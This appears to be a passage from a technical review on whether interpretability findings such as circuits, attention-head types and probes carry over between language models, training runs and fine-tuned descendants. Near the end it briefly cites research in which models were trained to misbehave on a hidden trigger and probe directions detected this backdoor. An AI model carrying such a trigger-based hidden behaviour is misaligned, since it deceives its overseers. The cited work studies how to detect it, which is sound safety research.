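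Circuits from different bands overlapped slightly less than circuits from the same band. In the largest model, the average overlap was 36.6 per cent between bands and 38.5 per cent within them. The gap was statistically reliable in every model, but most of the variation appeared even when the researchers repeated the search within one band.

They then tested whether edges found in only one condition helped that condition more than the others. They started from the core, the edges common to all five conditions, and added the edges specific to one. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on the condition the edges came from and by 73.3 points, or 97 per cent as much, on the others. In the smallest model, the gain on the other conditions was 81 per cent as large. The specific edges were also unstable, since about nine in ten appeared in only one of the three searches.

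The strict core, made up of the edges found in all five conditions, recovered only 14 per cent of the full circuit's accuracy in the largest model. Edges found in at least three conditions closed at least 99 per cent of the remaining gap in every model except the smallest, which performed the task poorly. Counting only the edges common to every circuit can therefore understate what the circuits share, because a component can matter to most circuits without appearing in all of them.

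The scoring method also made a large difference. Many studies keep all the outgoing edges of any component that has at least one edge in the circuit. This lets information through edges that the search rejected, so an incomplete circuit can look almost complete. For the strict core of the largest model, it raised accuracy by 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected edges.

To check whether these tests could detect two mechanisms where two existed, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. A token at the start of the prompt indicated whether the model should copy a word from the prompt or give an answer it had memorised. Seven models learned both rules. In six of these, ablating the attention heads after the first layer impaired only copying, and ablating the feed-forward layers there impaired only the memorised answers.

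In those six models, repeated searches for one rule produced circuits that overlapped by 79 per cent and worked equally well on each other's prompts. Circuits for different rules overlapped by 21 per cent, and edges specific to one rule did not help with the other. The tests can therefore detect distinct mechanisms, at least in small models trained to have them.

The evidence for a single mechanism is strongest for copying, a task the researchers chose partly because it requires only one kind of computation. A smaller experiment on subject-verb agreement also found that circuits worked across frequency bands, but neither experiment shows what would happen in a task that allows several strategies. ACDC keeps or removes each edge at all text positions at once, so two circuits could share an edge but use it at different positions.

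### Variants of one task

Rai and colleagues found larger differences when they changed the form of the prompts. They made variants of four tasks, including indirect-object prompts with three people instead of two, and searched for a circuit for each variant in GPT-2 small, a Qwen model and a Llama model. They then tested each circuit on related variants. In 43 of 136 pairs, both circuits worked on each other's variants. In 86 pairs only one did, and in 7 neither did. For the indirect-object task, the counts were 3, 14 and 4.

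One task was to recall which object was in which box. In the Qwen model, the circuit for questions about the first object in the list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth. A developer who studied only questions about the first object would have an explanation that fails for other questions.

Failure in only one direction doesn't prove that the mechanisms differ, since one variant may need everything the other needs and more. The seven pairs that failed in both directions are better evidence. However, the researchers accounted for chance in the choice of test prompts but not for variation between repeated searches, so the search may have caused some of the failures. The amount of overlap was a poor guide to which pairs failed, with a median of 45 per cent for pairs that failed in both directions and 54 per cent for pairs that worked in both.

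Circuits can also share components but perform different computations. Franco and colleagues (2026), cited by Bayat Makou and colleagues, found that the same name-copying head can carry different internal signals for different prompt templates. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, compared circuits for six tasks in five models. When they defined circuits by whole heads and feed-forward layers, one common method found mostly the same components for different examples of a task. But ablating another task's circuit hurt performance nearly as much as ablating the task's own circuit, with an average difference of 0.7 percentage points. Many of the shared components were feed-forward layers that may be necessary for almost any task.

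The difference was 29.4 points for circuits made of individual neurons, so these were much more specific to their tasks. But the neurons that recurred in at least half of a task's examples typically made up only about 4 per cent of the circuit for a single example. A circuit diagram can therefore be stable because it shows components that many tasks use, or it can be specific to a task but differ for almost every prompt.

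### Separating the three kinds of difference

Two circuits can differ because of how the search works, because the network has redundant routes, or because it performs distinct computations. Each explanation predicts a different experimental result.

| Source of the difference | Experiment | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| The search | Repeat it on the same network and kind of prompt | Repeated searches differ about as much as the circuits being compared |
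| Redundant routes | Remove each route from the full network, then both | The behaviour survives either removal but not both |
| Distinct computations | Test each circuit on the other's prompts | Each works on its own prompts and fails on the other's |

By the first test, most of the variation between Bayat Makou's frequency bands comes from the search. The order effect in ACDC also comes from the search, although redundancy in the network may be what makes more than one result possible.

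Showing redundancy requires the second test, because two circuits that each work alone may not be able to replace each other in the full network. Bayat Makou and colleagues acknowledge that their results are consistent with independent routes but do not establish them. Chen and colleagues provide more direct evidence by testing the removal of the three core edges from the otherwise intact GPT-2. Removing any one edge left accuracy at 99.8 per cent or higher, while removing any two reduced it to about 31 per cent. The three edges form one path, so removing one cuts that path, and other routes must provide the answer. Removing a second edge must affect those routes as well. Unlike the circuit searches, this experiment leaves the rest of the network running and uses no trained mask.

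The third test identified the two rules in the small transformers and gives some evidence of distinct computations in Rai's task variants. But a circuit that passes on both kinds of prompt may contain two mechanisms. Rai and colleagues showed this in the Llama model by searching for a circuit on an equal mixture of arithmetic and box-task prompts. The arithmetic circuit had a faithfulness of −0.17 on the box task, and the box circuit had 0.12 on arithmetic. The circuit from the mixture reached 0.92 on arithmetic and 0.70 on the box task, and 98 per cent of its edges appeared in at least one of the separate circuits. To detect such a combination, researchers have to search on each kind of prompt separately.

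All three tests also require the same search method. Li and Subramani found that two methods' circuits for the same task overlapped by an average of 23 per cent, while one method's circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 56 per cent. Two teams using different methods on identical models could therefore find circuits that differ more than those one method finds for different tasks.

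## Circuits and attention heads compared across language models

Repeated circuit searches can return different edges even in a single network, so many comparisons between networks look for components with the same role rather than matching edges. Attention heads suit this approach because researchers can test each one separately, checking which tokens it attends to and which outputs it makes more likely.

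### Induction heads and successor heads

The best-known recurring component is the induction head, the second of the two heads that continue repeated text. In the sequence "blue 7 fork blue", the first head records that "blue" came before "7". The induction head uses this record to find "7" and makes the model more likely to predict "7" next. The rule works for any tokens, so the model doesn't need to have seen "blue 7" in training.

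In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) examined 34 transformers during training. The weights of large models with feed-forward layers are hard to analyse, so they defined induction heads by their behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens. An induction head must attend to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence (prefix matching) and raise that token's score (copying). Models of every size with more than one layer developed such heads early in training, just as they became much better at using earlier text to predict later tokens.

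Induction heads play the same role in these models, but the definition does not require them to be in the same layer or to find the earlier token in the same way. When Olsson and colleagues removed induction heads from small models, the models became much worse at using earlier text. Their evidence for large models is mainly correlational. They argue that the simplest explanation is that small and large models use the same mechanisms, because many measurements change smoothly from one to the other.

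Wang et al. (2025), in *Towards Universality*, found induction circuits in Mamba, a type of language model that has no attention heads and instead carries a running state from token to token. The circuits had a structure analogous to those in transformers, except that information about a token entered the state one position later.

Successor heads turn an item in an ordered sequence into the next one, such as "Monday" into "Tuesday". In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) looked for them by passing each token through the first feed-forward layer, then through the weights that determine what a head writes, and converting the result into scores for possible next tokens. A head passes the test for "Monday" if "Tuesday" scores higher than every other day. They counted a head as a successor head if it passed for more than half the tokens in eight sequences, including the numbers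 up to 200, the months and the letters. By chance, a head that favoured a random member of each sequence would pass for only about 3 per cent.

Gould and colleagues found successor heads in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama 2 models with between 31 million and 12 billion parameters. They looked more closely at one head in a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model and found features for the last digit of an item's position. One of these features is active for "2", "32", "February", "second" and "twelve". A probe trained only on numerals gave the correct last digit for 94 of 102 other tokens, and the researchers observed similar number representations in other models. They say their evidence supports "a weak form of universality". It shows that each model has at least one successor head, but not that the models have the same number of these heads or have them in the same place.

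### One method carried out by changing heads

Models can share a type of attention head without sharing the circuit it belongs to. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) tracked whole circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, all trained on the same 300 billion tokens. The researchers used four simple tasks, including indirect object identification and completing "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. At each checkpoint, they scored the edges with gradients and looked for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80 per cent of the full model's performance.

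The same kinds of attention heads appeared after similar amounts of training in models of different sizes. Most models had induction heads soon after 2 billion tokens. Name-mover heads, which copy the right name to the output, appeared between 2 and 8 billion tokens.

Individual heads did not keep their roles, however. In the 160-million-parameter model, a head in layer 4 became a name mover after 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped being one at 30 billion. The main successor head, in layer 5, lost its role near the end of training while a head in layer 11 took it on. The model's performance stayed about the same throughout.

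To find out whether the method had changed too, Tigges and colleagues divided indirect object identification into three steps. First, some heads detect the repeated name. Next, others pass this information on so the name movers attend to the right name. Finally, the name movers raise the right name's score, while copy-suppression heads lower the scores of repeated names the model is already likely to predict. For each step, they measured the effect of removing its heads as a share of the effect of removing everything that could have contributed to that step.

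These shares stayed stable through training and were generally above 50 per cent in models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and above 70 per cent for the last step. This is evidence that the models use a common method, but a share of 50 per cent means that components outside the description account for half of the effect, and those components could differ between models. The circuits also differed in detail. The larger models used duplicate-token heads, one of the types that detect repetition, but the 160-million-parameter model did not. Circuit size correlated with model size at 0.6 to 0.9, depending on the task.

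Copy-suppression heads have opposite effects on the task in GPT-2 small and Pythia. In GPT-2 small, they make the answer worse by lowering the score of the right name, whereas in Pythia they improve the answer by lowering the score of the repeated name. This difference is consistent with the low score that Sun and Toneva's procedure gave for GPT-2 and Pythia circuits, even though both families have name movers.

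Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that they studied one model family and tasks easy enough for small models. Harder tasks may allow a wider range of methods.

### Many runs of one recipe

Models of different sizes must differ in their circuits to some extent because they have different numbers of heads. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) removed this difference by comparing runs that differed only in their seed. They trained 1,210 models in 26 configurations. Twenty-four configurations had 2, 4 or 8 layers and 8 or 16 heads per layer, with or without feed-forward layers, and used either Adam or AdamW as the optimiser. Each had 50 runs on 2 billion tokens. The other two used the GPT-2 small architecture, one with each optimiser, and had 5 runs each on 9 billion tokens.

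On a given prompt, a head's attention weights form a table with one row for each token that reads and one column for each token it can read from. Rows and columns stand for the same tokens in every run, so researchers can compare these tables directly. For head i in one run and head j in the same layer of run n, let s_ij(n) be the cosine similarity of their tables, averaged over 100 prompts. The stability of head i is then

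S_i = average over the other runs n of [the largest s_ij(n) over all heads j].

In the 8-layer model with 8 heads per layer and feed-forward layers, trained with the Adam optimiser, average stability fell from 1.0 in layer 1 to about 0.70 in layer 5 and was higher again in the last layers. Other configurations followed a similar pattern. In the 8- and 12-layer models, the least stable layer was between 40 and 80 per cent of the way through the network. The gap between the most and least stable layers grew with the number of layers.

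Matching heads also tended to be at similar depths in the two networks. When Bali and colleagues let each head match any head in the other network, most of the best matches were still in the same layer. Matches for heads in the middle layers were more often in a neighbouring layer.

### What the head-matching score measures

Bali and colleagues do not report how high unrelated heads would score, and their scores may not be low. Suppose one head always attends to the preceding token and another always attends to the first token. On a prompt with n tokens, their tables agree only in the first two rows, so their cosine similarity is 2/n, which is 0.4 for 5 tokens and 0.04 for 50. Stability fell sharply when the researchers lengthened their prompts from 5 to 50 tokens, and this may be partly because heads were less similar by chance on the longer prompts.

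Choosing the best of 8 or 16 candidates raises the score further, particularly if many candidates are alike. Heads in the early and late layers resembled others in their own layer, while middle-layer heads were more distinct. A head in layer 1 may therefore have had several good matches and a head in layer 5 only one or none. This could produce part of the dip even if training reproduced every layer equally well. Researchers could correct for this by measuring how well a head matches other heads in its own run. Gurnee and colleagues subtracted a baseline for a similar reason when they compared neurons.

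Several heads in one run can have the same best match in the other, so even perfect scores would not show that the two runs have the same number of heads of each type.

Heads with similar attention patterns can have different functions, because the pattern shows where a head reads but not what it writes. Name movers and copy-suppression heads both attend to earlier names, but name movers raise the score of the name they read, while copy-suppression heads lower it. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) compares heads that attend to the preceding token, which supply induction heads with a record of that token, across seeds of Pythia models with 14 million to 410 million parameters. It treats their attention pattern as necessary but not sufficient for establishing what they do. The heads appeared earlier in larger models, and their pattern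 became stronger.

Bali and colleagues also measured each head's importance by setting its output to zero and recording the rise in perplexity. They report that unstable heads became more important than others in their layer as depth increased. If so, circuit diagrams would tend to include the heads that are hardest to find in another run. But the researchers describe the correlations as small and somewhat noisy. With only eight heads in a layer, a single correlation must exceed about 0.7 in size to be statistically significant, so the claim depends on the trend across layers.

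### Weight decay and the residual stream

The choice of optimiser had a clearer effect on head stability. AdamW, a version of Adam that applies weight decay separately, substantially raised stability in the 8- and 12-layer models with feed-forward layers and in all the models without them, while perplexity hardly changed. Stability rose little in shallow models with feed-forward layers.

Bali and colleagues suspected that large weights partly caused the instability. In all 18 configurations with more than two layers, layers with larger query weights tended to have less stable heads, although the correlation ranged from −0.03 to −0.96. Weight decay removed the differences between runs in the linear model with two equal inputs, but it only reduced them in these models.

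The comparison is cleanest in the smaller models, where both optimisers used the same learning rate. In the GPT-2-sized models, AdamW's learning rate was twice Adam's, so weight decay may not account for the whole improvement. Developers commonly train large language models with AdamW, so the fall to 0.70 under Adam may overstate how much heads vary in these models.

The residual stream appeared more stable than the heads in all the architectures. This is plausible because the model adds the heads' outputs together. If two heads together need to raise Tom's score by 4, they could contribute 3 and 1 in one run and 2 and 2 in another. However, the researchers scored the residual stream with CKA, which has its own chance level, and the heads with the best cosine similarity between attention tables. A CKA of 0.9 does not necessarily indicate closer agreement than a head score of 0.8, so the size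 of the difference has no clear meaning.

### Number comparison in three model families

In *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*, Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues (2026) looked for a common circuit in larger models from different developers. They tested six models, with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters, on prompts such as "Is 1923 > 1987? Answer:". Every model chose correctly between "Yes" and "No" at least 98 per cent of the time.

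They then patched one head's output from each "Yes" prompt into a run with the two numbers swapped. A score of 0 means the patch had no effect, and a score of 1 means it fully restored the original lead of "Yes" over "No".

| Model | Number of layers | Layer of the top head | Top head's score | Next head's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 28 | 17 | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36 | 24 | 0.37 | 0.20 |
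| Qwen3-4B | 36 | 22 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 18 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 15 | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 42 | 25 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

In Qwen2.5-3B, the two strongest heads were both in layer 24. When Bhardia and colleagues plotted the residual stream along the two directions in which it varied most, the "Yes" and "No" prompts separated after layer 24 but not before it. Pushing the activations along either head's main output direction often flipped the answer. A head in layer 20 supplied information to both layer 24 heads. One of them mainly drove a neuron that favours "Yes", and the other drove one that favours "No".

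The other Qwen models also had one or two prominent heads, about 60 to 67 per cent of the way through the network, and the prompts separated only after those heads. In Llama the prompts had already separated by layer 13, before the top head in layer 15. In Gemma they began to separate around layer 18. All six models were sensitive to the first digit of each number. Bhardia and colleagues concluded that the Qwen family uses a few localised heads, while Llama and Gemma spread the computation over many components.

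Their own numbers support only part of this contrast. Gemma has no dominant head, but Llama's top head stands out from the next one more clearly than Qwen2.5-7B's does. The Qwen models also differed from one another. The strongest measured connection between two heads scored 0.40 in Qwen3-1.7B, 0.15 in Qwen2.5-3B, 0.06 in Qwen2.5-7B and 0.02 in Qwen3-4B. The researchers did not trace connections in Llama or Gemma because they found no clear set of heads to start from, so they did not test whether the branching structure exists there.

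The plots are also weak evidence that information is absent. A model could represent the answer in a third direction, along which its activations vary less, and the plot would show no separation. Training a probe on the layers before the top head would be a better test. Overall, there is good evidence that the most influential heads differ in strength and position between these models, and weaker evidence that the models use different methods.

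### What two code models have in common

*What, Where, and How* (Wilam, 2026) compares two models that write code, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, on 58 concepts from Python and 57 from Rust rather than on a single task.

For the concept "for loop", one set of 50 prompts contains loops, and a second set contains the word "for" in other places, such as comments. Let A be the neurons in a layer whose activation exceeds 0.5 in magnitude on every prompt in the first set, and let B be the neurons that meet the same condition on the second set. The concept fraction is the share of A that is not in B. If A has 200 neurons and 150 of them are also in B, the fraction is 0.25. A high fraction means that many of the neurons in A respond to the loop and not just to the word.

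Concepts with high fractions in one model tended to have high fractions in the other, with rank correlations of 0.64 for Python and 0.67 for Rust. But the fractions peaked at different depths, around layers 17 to 19 of 28 in Qwen and in layers 6 to 7 of 32 in DeepSeek, whichever language the prompts used. Wilam concludes that universality holds for what models represent but not for where or how they process it.

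The agreement may come partly from the prompts. Wilam explains the fractions largely by how ambiguous each keyword is, and both models received the same keywords in the same contexts. Also, 34 of the 58 Python concepts are built-in names, whose fractions averaged only 0.02 and 0.06 in the two models. A general difference between built-in names and other concepts could therefore account for much of the Python correlation.

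The difference in position also depends on the measure. If one model's activations are generally larger than the other's, the two models' activations will pass a fixed threshold of 0.5 in different layers, even if both models process the concept at the same depth. Linear probes in Qwen distinguished loops and 23 other Python concepts from other uses of the same words with at least 97.6 per cent accuracy in every layer, so the information was available well before the peak.

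The causal evidence covers only Qwen and Python. To pass the test, removing a concept's neurons had to harm prompts with the concept more than prompts with only the keyword, and this gap had to be larger than the gap from removing the same number of random neurons. Of the seven concepts with reported results, four clearly passed, two passed narrowly and one failed. Nobody has yet shown that the corresponding DeepSeek neurons have the same function.

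### Shared circuits in vision models

In *Cross-Model Circuit Discovery*, Thasarathan, Kowal and colleagues compared complete circuits in pairs of large vision models. They trained a single dictionary of features across the layers of both models, then pruned it to find each model's circuit for a class, such as "rabbit". The features in both circuits, typically a few hundred per pair, were enough for 89 to 98 per cent of the full circuits' accuracy in both models. Hundreds of other features were available in both models but were part of only one of the two circuits. Two models can therefore share a feature but weight it differently in the same decision.

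A joint dictionary can overstate what two models have in common, because its training rewards sparsity and so can favour one shared feature over two separate ones. Suppose one model recognises rabbits by their ears and the other by their fur. Nearly every photograph of a rabbit shows both, so a single "rabbit" feature could reproduce both models' answers. The shared circuit would then be highly accurate even though the models rely on different cues.

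High accuracy thus shows that the shared features are sufficient, but not that each model used them before the researchers fitted the dictionary. Pictures with rabbit ears and no fur would help separate the two possibilities. Researchers could also train a joint dictionary on two models built to use different methods. If the shared part were just as accurate there, high accuracy would be weak evidence of a common mechanism.

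Thasarathan and colleagues also transferred a class from one model to another without training the second model further. The transferred part had to work with the rest of the receiving model, and a dictionary that only described both models' outputs would not obviously allow this. The transfer is therefore better evidence of compatible computation than the accuracy figures alone.

### Seed, size, family and data

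The language-model comparisons differ in how many things they changed at once.

| Main difference | Study | What else differed | What recurred most clearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | Bali and colleagues | Nothing by design | Attention patterns in early and late layers |
| Size | Tigges and colleagues | Initial weights | Types of head and the order of steps |
| Family | Bhardia and colleagues | Size, data and initial weights | Sensitivity to the first digit |
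| Family and data | Wilam | Initial weights | Which concepts have many dedicated neurons |

A match between model families is stronger evidence of universality than a match between seeds, because families differ in more than their seeds. But a mismatch between families is weaker evidence against universality than one between seeds. If two runs of one recipe already differ in their middle-layer heads, a similar difference between Qwen and Llama may have nothing to do with their families. Bhardia et al. and Wilam each studied only one instance of each model, so they could not measure how much runs of the same recipe differ. None of the four studies varied only the data. Wilam accepts that the differences between the two code models could come from their data, architecture, initial weights or course of training.

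The missing baseline would require several training runs of a model with billions of parameters. The largest models that Bali and colleagues trained have 124 million parameters, and *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* covers models with up to 410 million. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025), which looks for heads that help resolve ambiguous words, uses nine seeds of a model with 14 million. None of these studies compares seeds near the scale of current frontier models.

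Results from small models do not show whether two runs of a frontier model would have more heads in common than two runs of a small one. Bali and colleagues found that the gap between stable and unstable layers widened as they added layers, which suggests that the middle layers of very deep models could differ even more between runs. Tigges and colleagues found that larger models generally kept more of the same components in their circuits during training, and the predictions of Fehlauer's larger models grew more alike late in training. These trends concern different properties (attention patterns, circuit membership within one run, and predictions), so all three could continue as models grow.

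## When an explanation of one model holds for another

Without repeated training runs of a frontier model, anyone who applies an explanation of one large model to another has to argue from evidence about smaller models. That evidence has led to two arguments with opposite conclusions.

### The argument against carrying an explanation over

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, write that even a perfectly faithful explanation describes only one arbitrary member of the Rashomon set. The full argument runs as follows:

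1. Many near-optimal models exist.
2. They differ in mechanism.
3. Training could have returned any of them.
4. So an explanation of one says nothing about the others.

Many near-optimal networks exist, since renumbering a network's neurons gives a huge number of weight settings with the same loss. These copies arguably don't matter, though, and Huh and colleagues suggested that the number of really different good models may shrink as models have to do more tasks. Nobody has measured whether this happens in large language models. In D'Amour's experiments, 50 image classifiers were almost equally accurate on ordinary photographs but varied in accuracy on pixelated ones.

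The evidence that good models differ in mechanism is weaker than it looks, because some of the apparent differences may come from the interpretability methods. Madsen and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Brunet and others in which models with nearly identical accuracy assigned attributions of opposite sign to the same feature. But attribution methods can themselves produce such differences, and circuit searches can return different circuits from a single network. Differences in behaviour, such as those between McCoy's copies of BERT, are better evidence because they don't depend on an interpretability method, although some could come from a difference as small as a changed threshold.

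The argument only requires that training could have returned several models that differ in the respects the explanation describes. Researchers can test this for a given training procedure by repeating it. The stronger claim, that training could have returned any of these models, is false. With two equal inputs, gradient descent from small initial weights never reaches (3, −2), and weight decay brings every run to the same weights.

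The conclusion is still too strong. Fisher's ranges of variable importance hold for every good model in the class, however many there are. Someone who has studied only one model doesn't know which of its properties the others share, and this is a good reason to withhold trust until someone has examined more models. But it doesn't show that no part of an explanation holds for the other models.

### The argument for carrying it over

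The optimistic argument needs more premises:

1. The same features recur in the models that researchers have examined.
2. Those models are representative of the model in question.
3. The features recur at the level of description that the explanation uses.
4. They include the features that matter for the behaviour.
5. So the explanation carries over.

Standard crosscoders find recurring features too easily because they are biased toward shared features, according to *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026). The sparsity penalty can have the opposite effect, so *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026) avoids it. Neither bias affects the evidence on induction heads, which researchers identified in each model separately by testing what the heads do.

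Researchers mostly study models that are small, open, or both, so a result from six such models may not hold for a much larger one. Testing different architectures helps to some extent. For example, induction circuits also form in Mamba, which has no attention heads, so they do not depend on one architecture. But testing only small models, however varied, doesn't show whether a result holds for larger ones.

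Finding the same types of component in two models isn't enough to reuse one model's circuit diagram for the other. Types of attention head recur across Pythia models, but individual heads change roles during training, and heads in the middle layers match poorly between seeds. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) recommend testing an explanation under changed conditions to find the level of abstraction at which it stays true. In one of their examples, individual features varied between sparse autoencoders trained independently on the same model, but the subspaces those features occupied were reproducible. The more abstract explanation predicts less, as does the description that covers both the Clock and Pizza algorithms.

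Finally, the features that recur across models may not be the ones that matter. The few universal neurons in GPT-2 models affect predictions, but experiments on ordinary text provide little evidence about rare behaviour. The BERT copies behaved fairly consistently in five of the six categories of HANS but less so in the sixth, and someone auditing a model for dangerous behaviour may be interested in behaviour that similarly varies between copies.

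### Trott's five kinds of correspondence

In his 2025 paper *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, the cognitive scientist Sean Trott tried to specify what could carry over from one language model to another. *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited* is his plain-language account of that paper.

Trott imagines a researcher who studies how Pythia-14M connects "quick" and "brown" to "fox" in "The quick brown fox jumped over the lazy dog". She concludes that heads 1 and 2 in layer 4 do this. He argues that she has no reason to expect the same head numbers in a retrained model. A layer adds up the outputs of its heads, so their order doesn't affect the result. If the retrained model also used two of the four heads in that layer, the chance that they were again heads 1 and 2 would be one in six. The layer number is less arbitrary, because a head can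 use only what earlier layers have produced.

A broader claim about these heads might still hold for other models. Trott proposes five "axes" on which components of two models can correspond.

| Axis | What corresponds | A claim that might carry over |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | What the component does | Without these heads, the model loses track of which adjective belongs to which noun |
| Developmental | When it appears in training | The heads appear after about 2 billion tokens |
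| Positional | Its layer or relative depth | The heads are about halfway through the network |
| Relational | Its connections to other components | The heads read from heads that attend to the preceding token |
| Configurational | Its place in the space of weights or activations | The heads' weights lie in a particular region |

Trott considers function the minimum requirement and treats the other axes as additional evidence. Induction heads do well on the first four axes, but he knows of no study that has tested them on the fifth.

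For his own test, he chose heads that attend to the preceding token, and examined nine seeds at each of four Pythia sizes. He gave the models sentences from ten English stories at 16 points in training. For a sentence of n tokens, he scored each head by its average attention to the preceding token,

R = (1/(n − 1)) Σ A(i, i − 1), summed from i = 2 to n,

where A(i, i − 1) is the share of attention that goes from token i to the token before it.

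In each model, the highest-scoring head's score followed a similar curve in every seed, rising sharply after about 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens. The correlation between two models' curves averaged 0.99 for different seeds of the same size and 0.95 for models of different sizes. The heads' positions were less consistent. In the smallest model, the heads tended to form in layer 3 in some seeds and layer 4 in others, and positions agreed little between sizes.

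The high correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because any two curves that start low, rise once and level off will correlate strongly. The similar timing of the rise is better evidence. Trott also tracked only the highest score in each model, which shows that at least one such head exists but not how many there are. Because he measured only where the heads attend, his experiment tests the developmental and positional axes but not the functional one, which he considers essential.

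### How many runs are enough

Suppose researchers find a mechanism in all n runs they examine. Let p be the share of all possible runs of that training procedure that lack the mechanism. The probability of finding it in n random runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound on p is the value at which this probability falls to 5 per cent:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

With five runs, the bound is 45 per cent, so a mechanism found in all five could still be missing from nearly half of all runs. If one of the five lacks the mechanism, the bound is higher.

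| Runs examined | Upper bound if all have the mechanism | Upper bound if one lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 100% |
| 5 | 45% | 66% |
| 9 | 28% | 43% |
| 50 | 6% | 9% |

The bound is a worst case rather than a best guess. If every value of p seemed equally likely beforehand, the chance that the next run lacks the mechanism is 1/(n + 2), or 14 per cent after five successes and 2 per cent after fifty. The first team in the opening case studied only one run, so its data alone barely limit how many other runs could lack its circuit.

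Both calculations assume that the researchers chose the mechanism before looking at the runs. Suppose a model could learn 1,000 features, each of which appears in half of all runs. If a researcher searches five runs for shared features, each feature has a 1 in 32 chance of appearing in all five, so about 31 will do so by luck. A researcher who called these features universal would be wrong about every one. Testing them on new runs would reveal the mistake.

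The number of runs can also be smaller than it seems. McCoy's 100 copies of BERT all came from one pretrained model, so they count as one run for a mechanism that formed during pretraining. D'Amour's 100 copies came from five pretrained models, so they count as five.

Most importantly, the bounds apply only to runs of the same training procedure. Fifty runs of a small Pythia model give no statistical bound for a model with a different architecture, more training data or a thousand times as many parameters. Extending an explanation to such a model requires either a theory of why the mechanism forms or tests of the model itself.

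### Descendants of one model

A fine-tuned model starts from its base model's weights, so it is not an independent run. Head 5 in layer 10 of a chat model began as head 5 in layer 10 of its base model. Heads at the same position can therefore correspond in related models, although head positions are arbitrary between independent runs. For the same reason, finding the same mechanism in ten chat models with the same base model does not provide ten independent pieces of evidence for universality.

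*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) tests whether a probe for harmful requests still works on models derived from the one it was trained on. Tsatsos trained probes on four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, using safe and unsafe prompts that shared alarming words, such as "kill" applied to a Python process and to a person. He then applied each probe unchanged to the developer's chat version of that base model and to a reasoning model that DeepSeek made by fine-tuning the same base on text from a stronger model.

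In these descendants, the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one had turned by 17 to 35 degrees, but the probability that the probe scored a random unsafe prompt above a random safe one changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. This is partly because a probe off by 35 degrees still picks up cos 35°, or 82 per cent, of the distance between the two groups. In the reasoning models, the probes kept 88 to 98 per cent of this distance.

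A probe can transfer between models even if its label is wrong. On a separate test set, the probes flagged 29 to 42 per cent of harmless prompts that sounded harmful, so they partly detect the appearance of harm. The experiment also does not show that the models use this direction to decide anything. It does show how much ancestry can matter, especially when compared with a result that Tsatsos cites from MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024). They trained models to misbehave when a trigger appeared and found directions that detected this behaviour. The directions worked across models with different hidden goals if the models shared a base model, but not across models with different bases.

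*Rewired or Gated?* (Pandere, Ranka and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on circuits from a comparison of base and chat versions of a Llama, a Qwen and a Gemma model with 3 to 4 billion parameters. Each prompt contained a false statement, such as that Lionel Messi plays basketball, and the model could follow either the prompt or its own knowledge. Base models followed the prompt in 65 to 87 per cent of cases, and chat models in 22 to 37 per cent.

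Despite this change in behaviour, eight or nine of the ten most important heads were the same in both versions. Amplifying or suppressing the heads shifted the answers in the predicted direction in all 36 tests, six for each of the six models. The versions shared a smaller proportion of their connections, 28 to 38 of the top 50 edges. Repeated searches of one network can also return different edges, so fine-tuning may not explain the whole difference. Pandere and colleagues conclude that tools built on base models should transfer to their chat versions. Their results make this plausible for tools that act on particular heads, but the strength of the effect will differ, because changing the same heads moved the chat models' answers less.

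How much of a circuit remains after fine-tuning seems to depend on whether the base model could already do the task. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) reports that GPT-2 small kept a similar circuit after further training on choosing a later year, which it could already do. In *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) chose mathematical tasks that the base models did badly. The circuits' edges changed two to three times as much as their nodes. Some of this difference may come from how changes are counted, since a node can stay in a circuit while most of its edges change. Still, an explanation that names the components will probably hold up better after fine-tuning than one that describes their connections.

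Explanations are most likely to fail after fine-tuning when they concern the behaviour it is meant to change. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du (2025) found that the direction for truthfulness was very similar before and after post-training, and that interventions using it transferred well. The direction for refusing a request differed and transferred only to a limited extent. Fine-tuning can also leave a mechanism in place but stop the model from using it. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Lee and colleagues in which a common method of training on human preferences bypassed an ability from pretraining. An explanation of the old mechanism would then still be accurate but no longer explain the behaviour.

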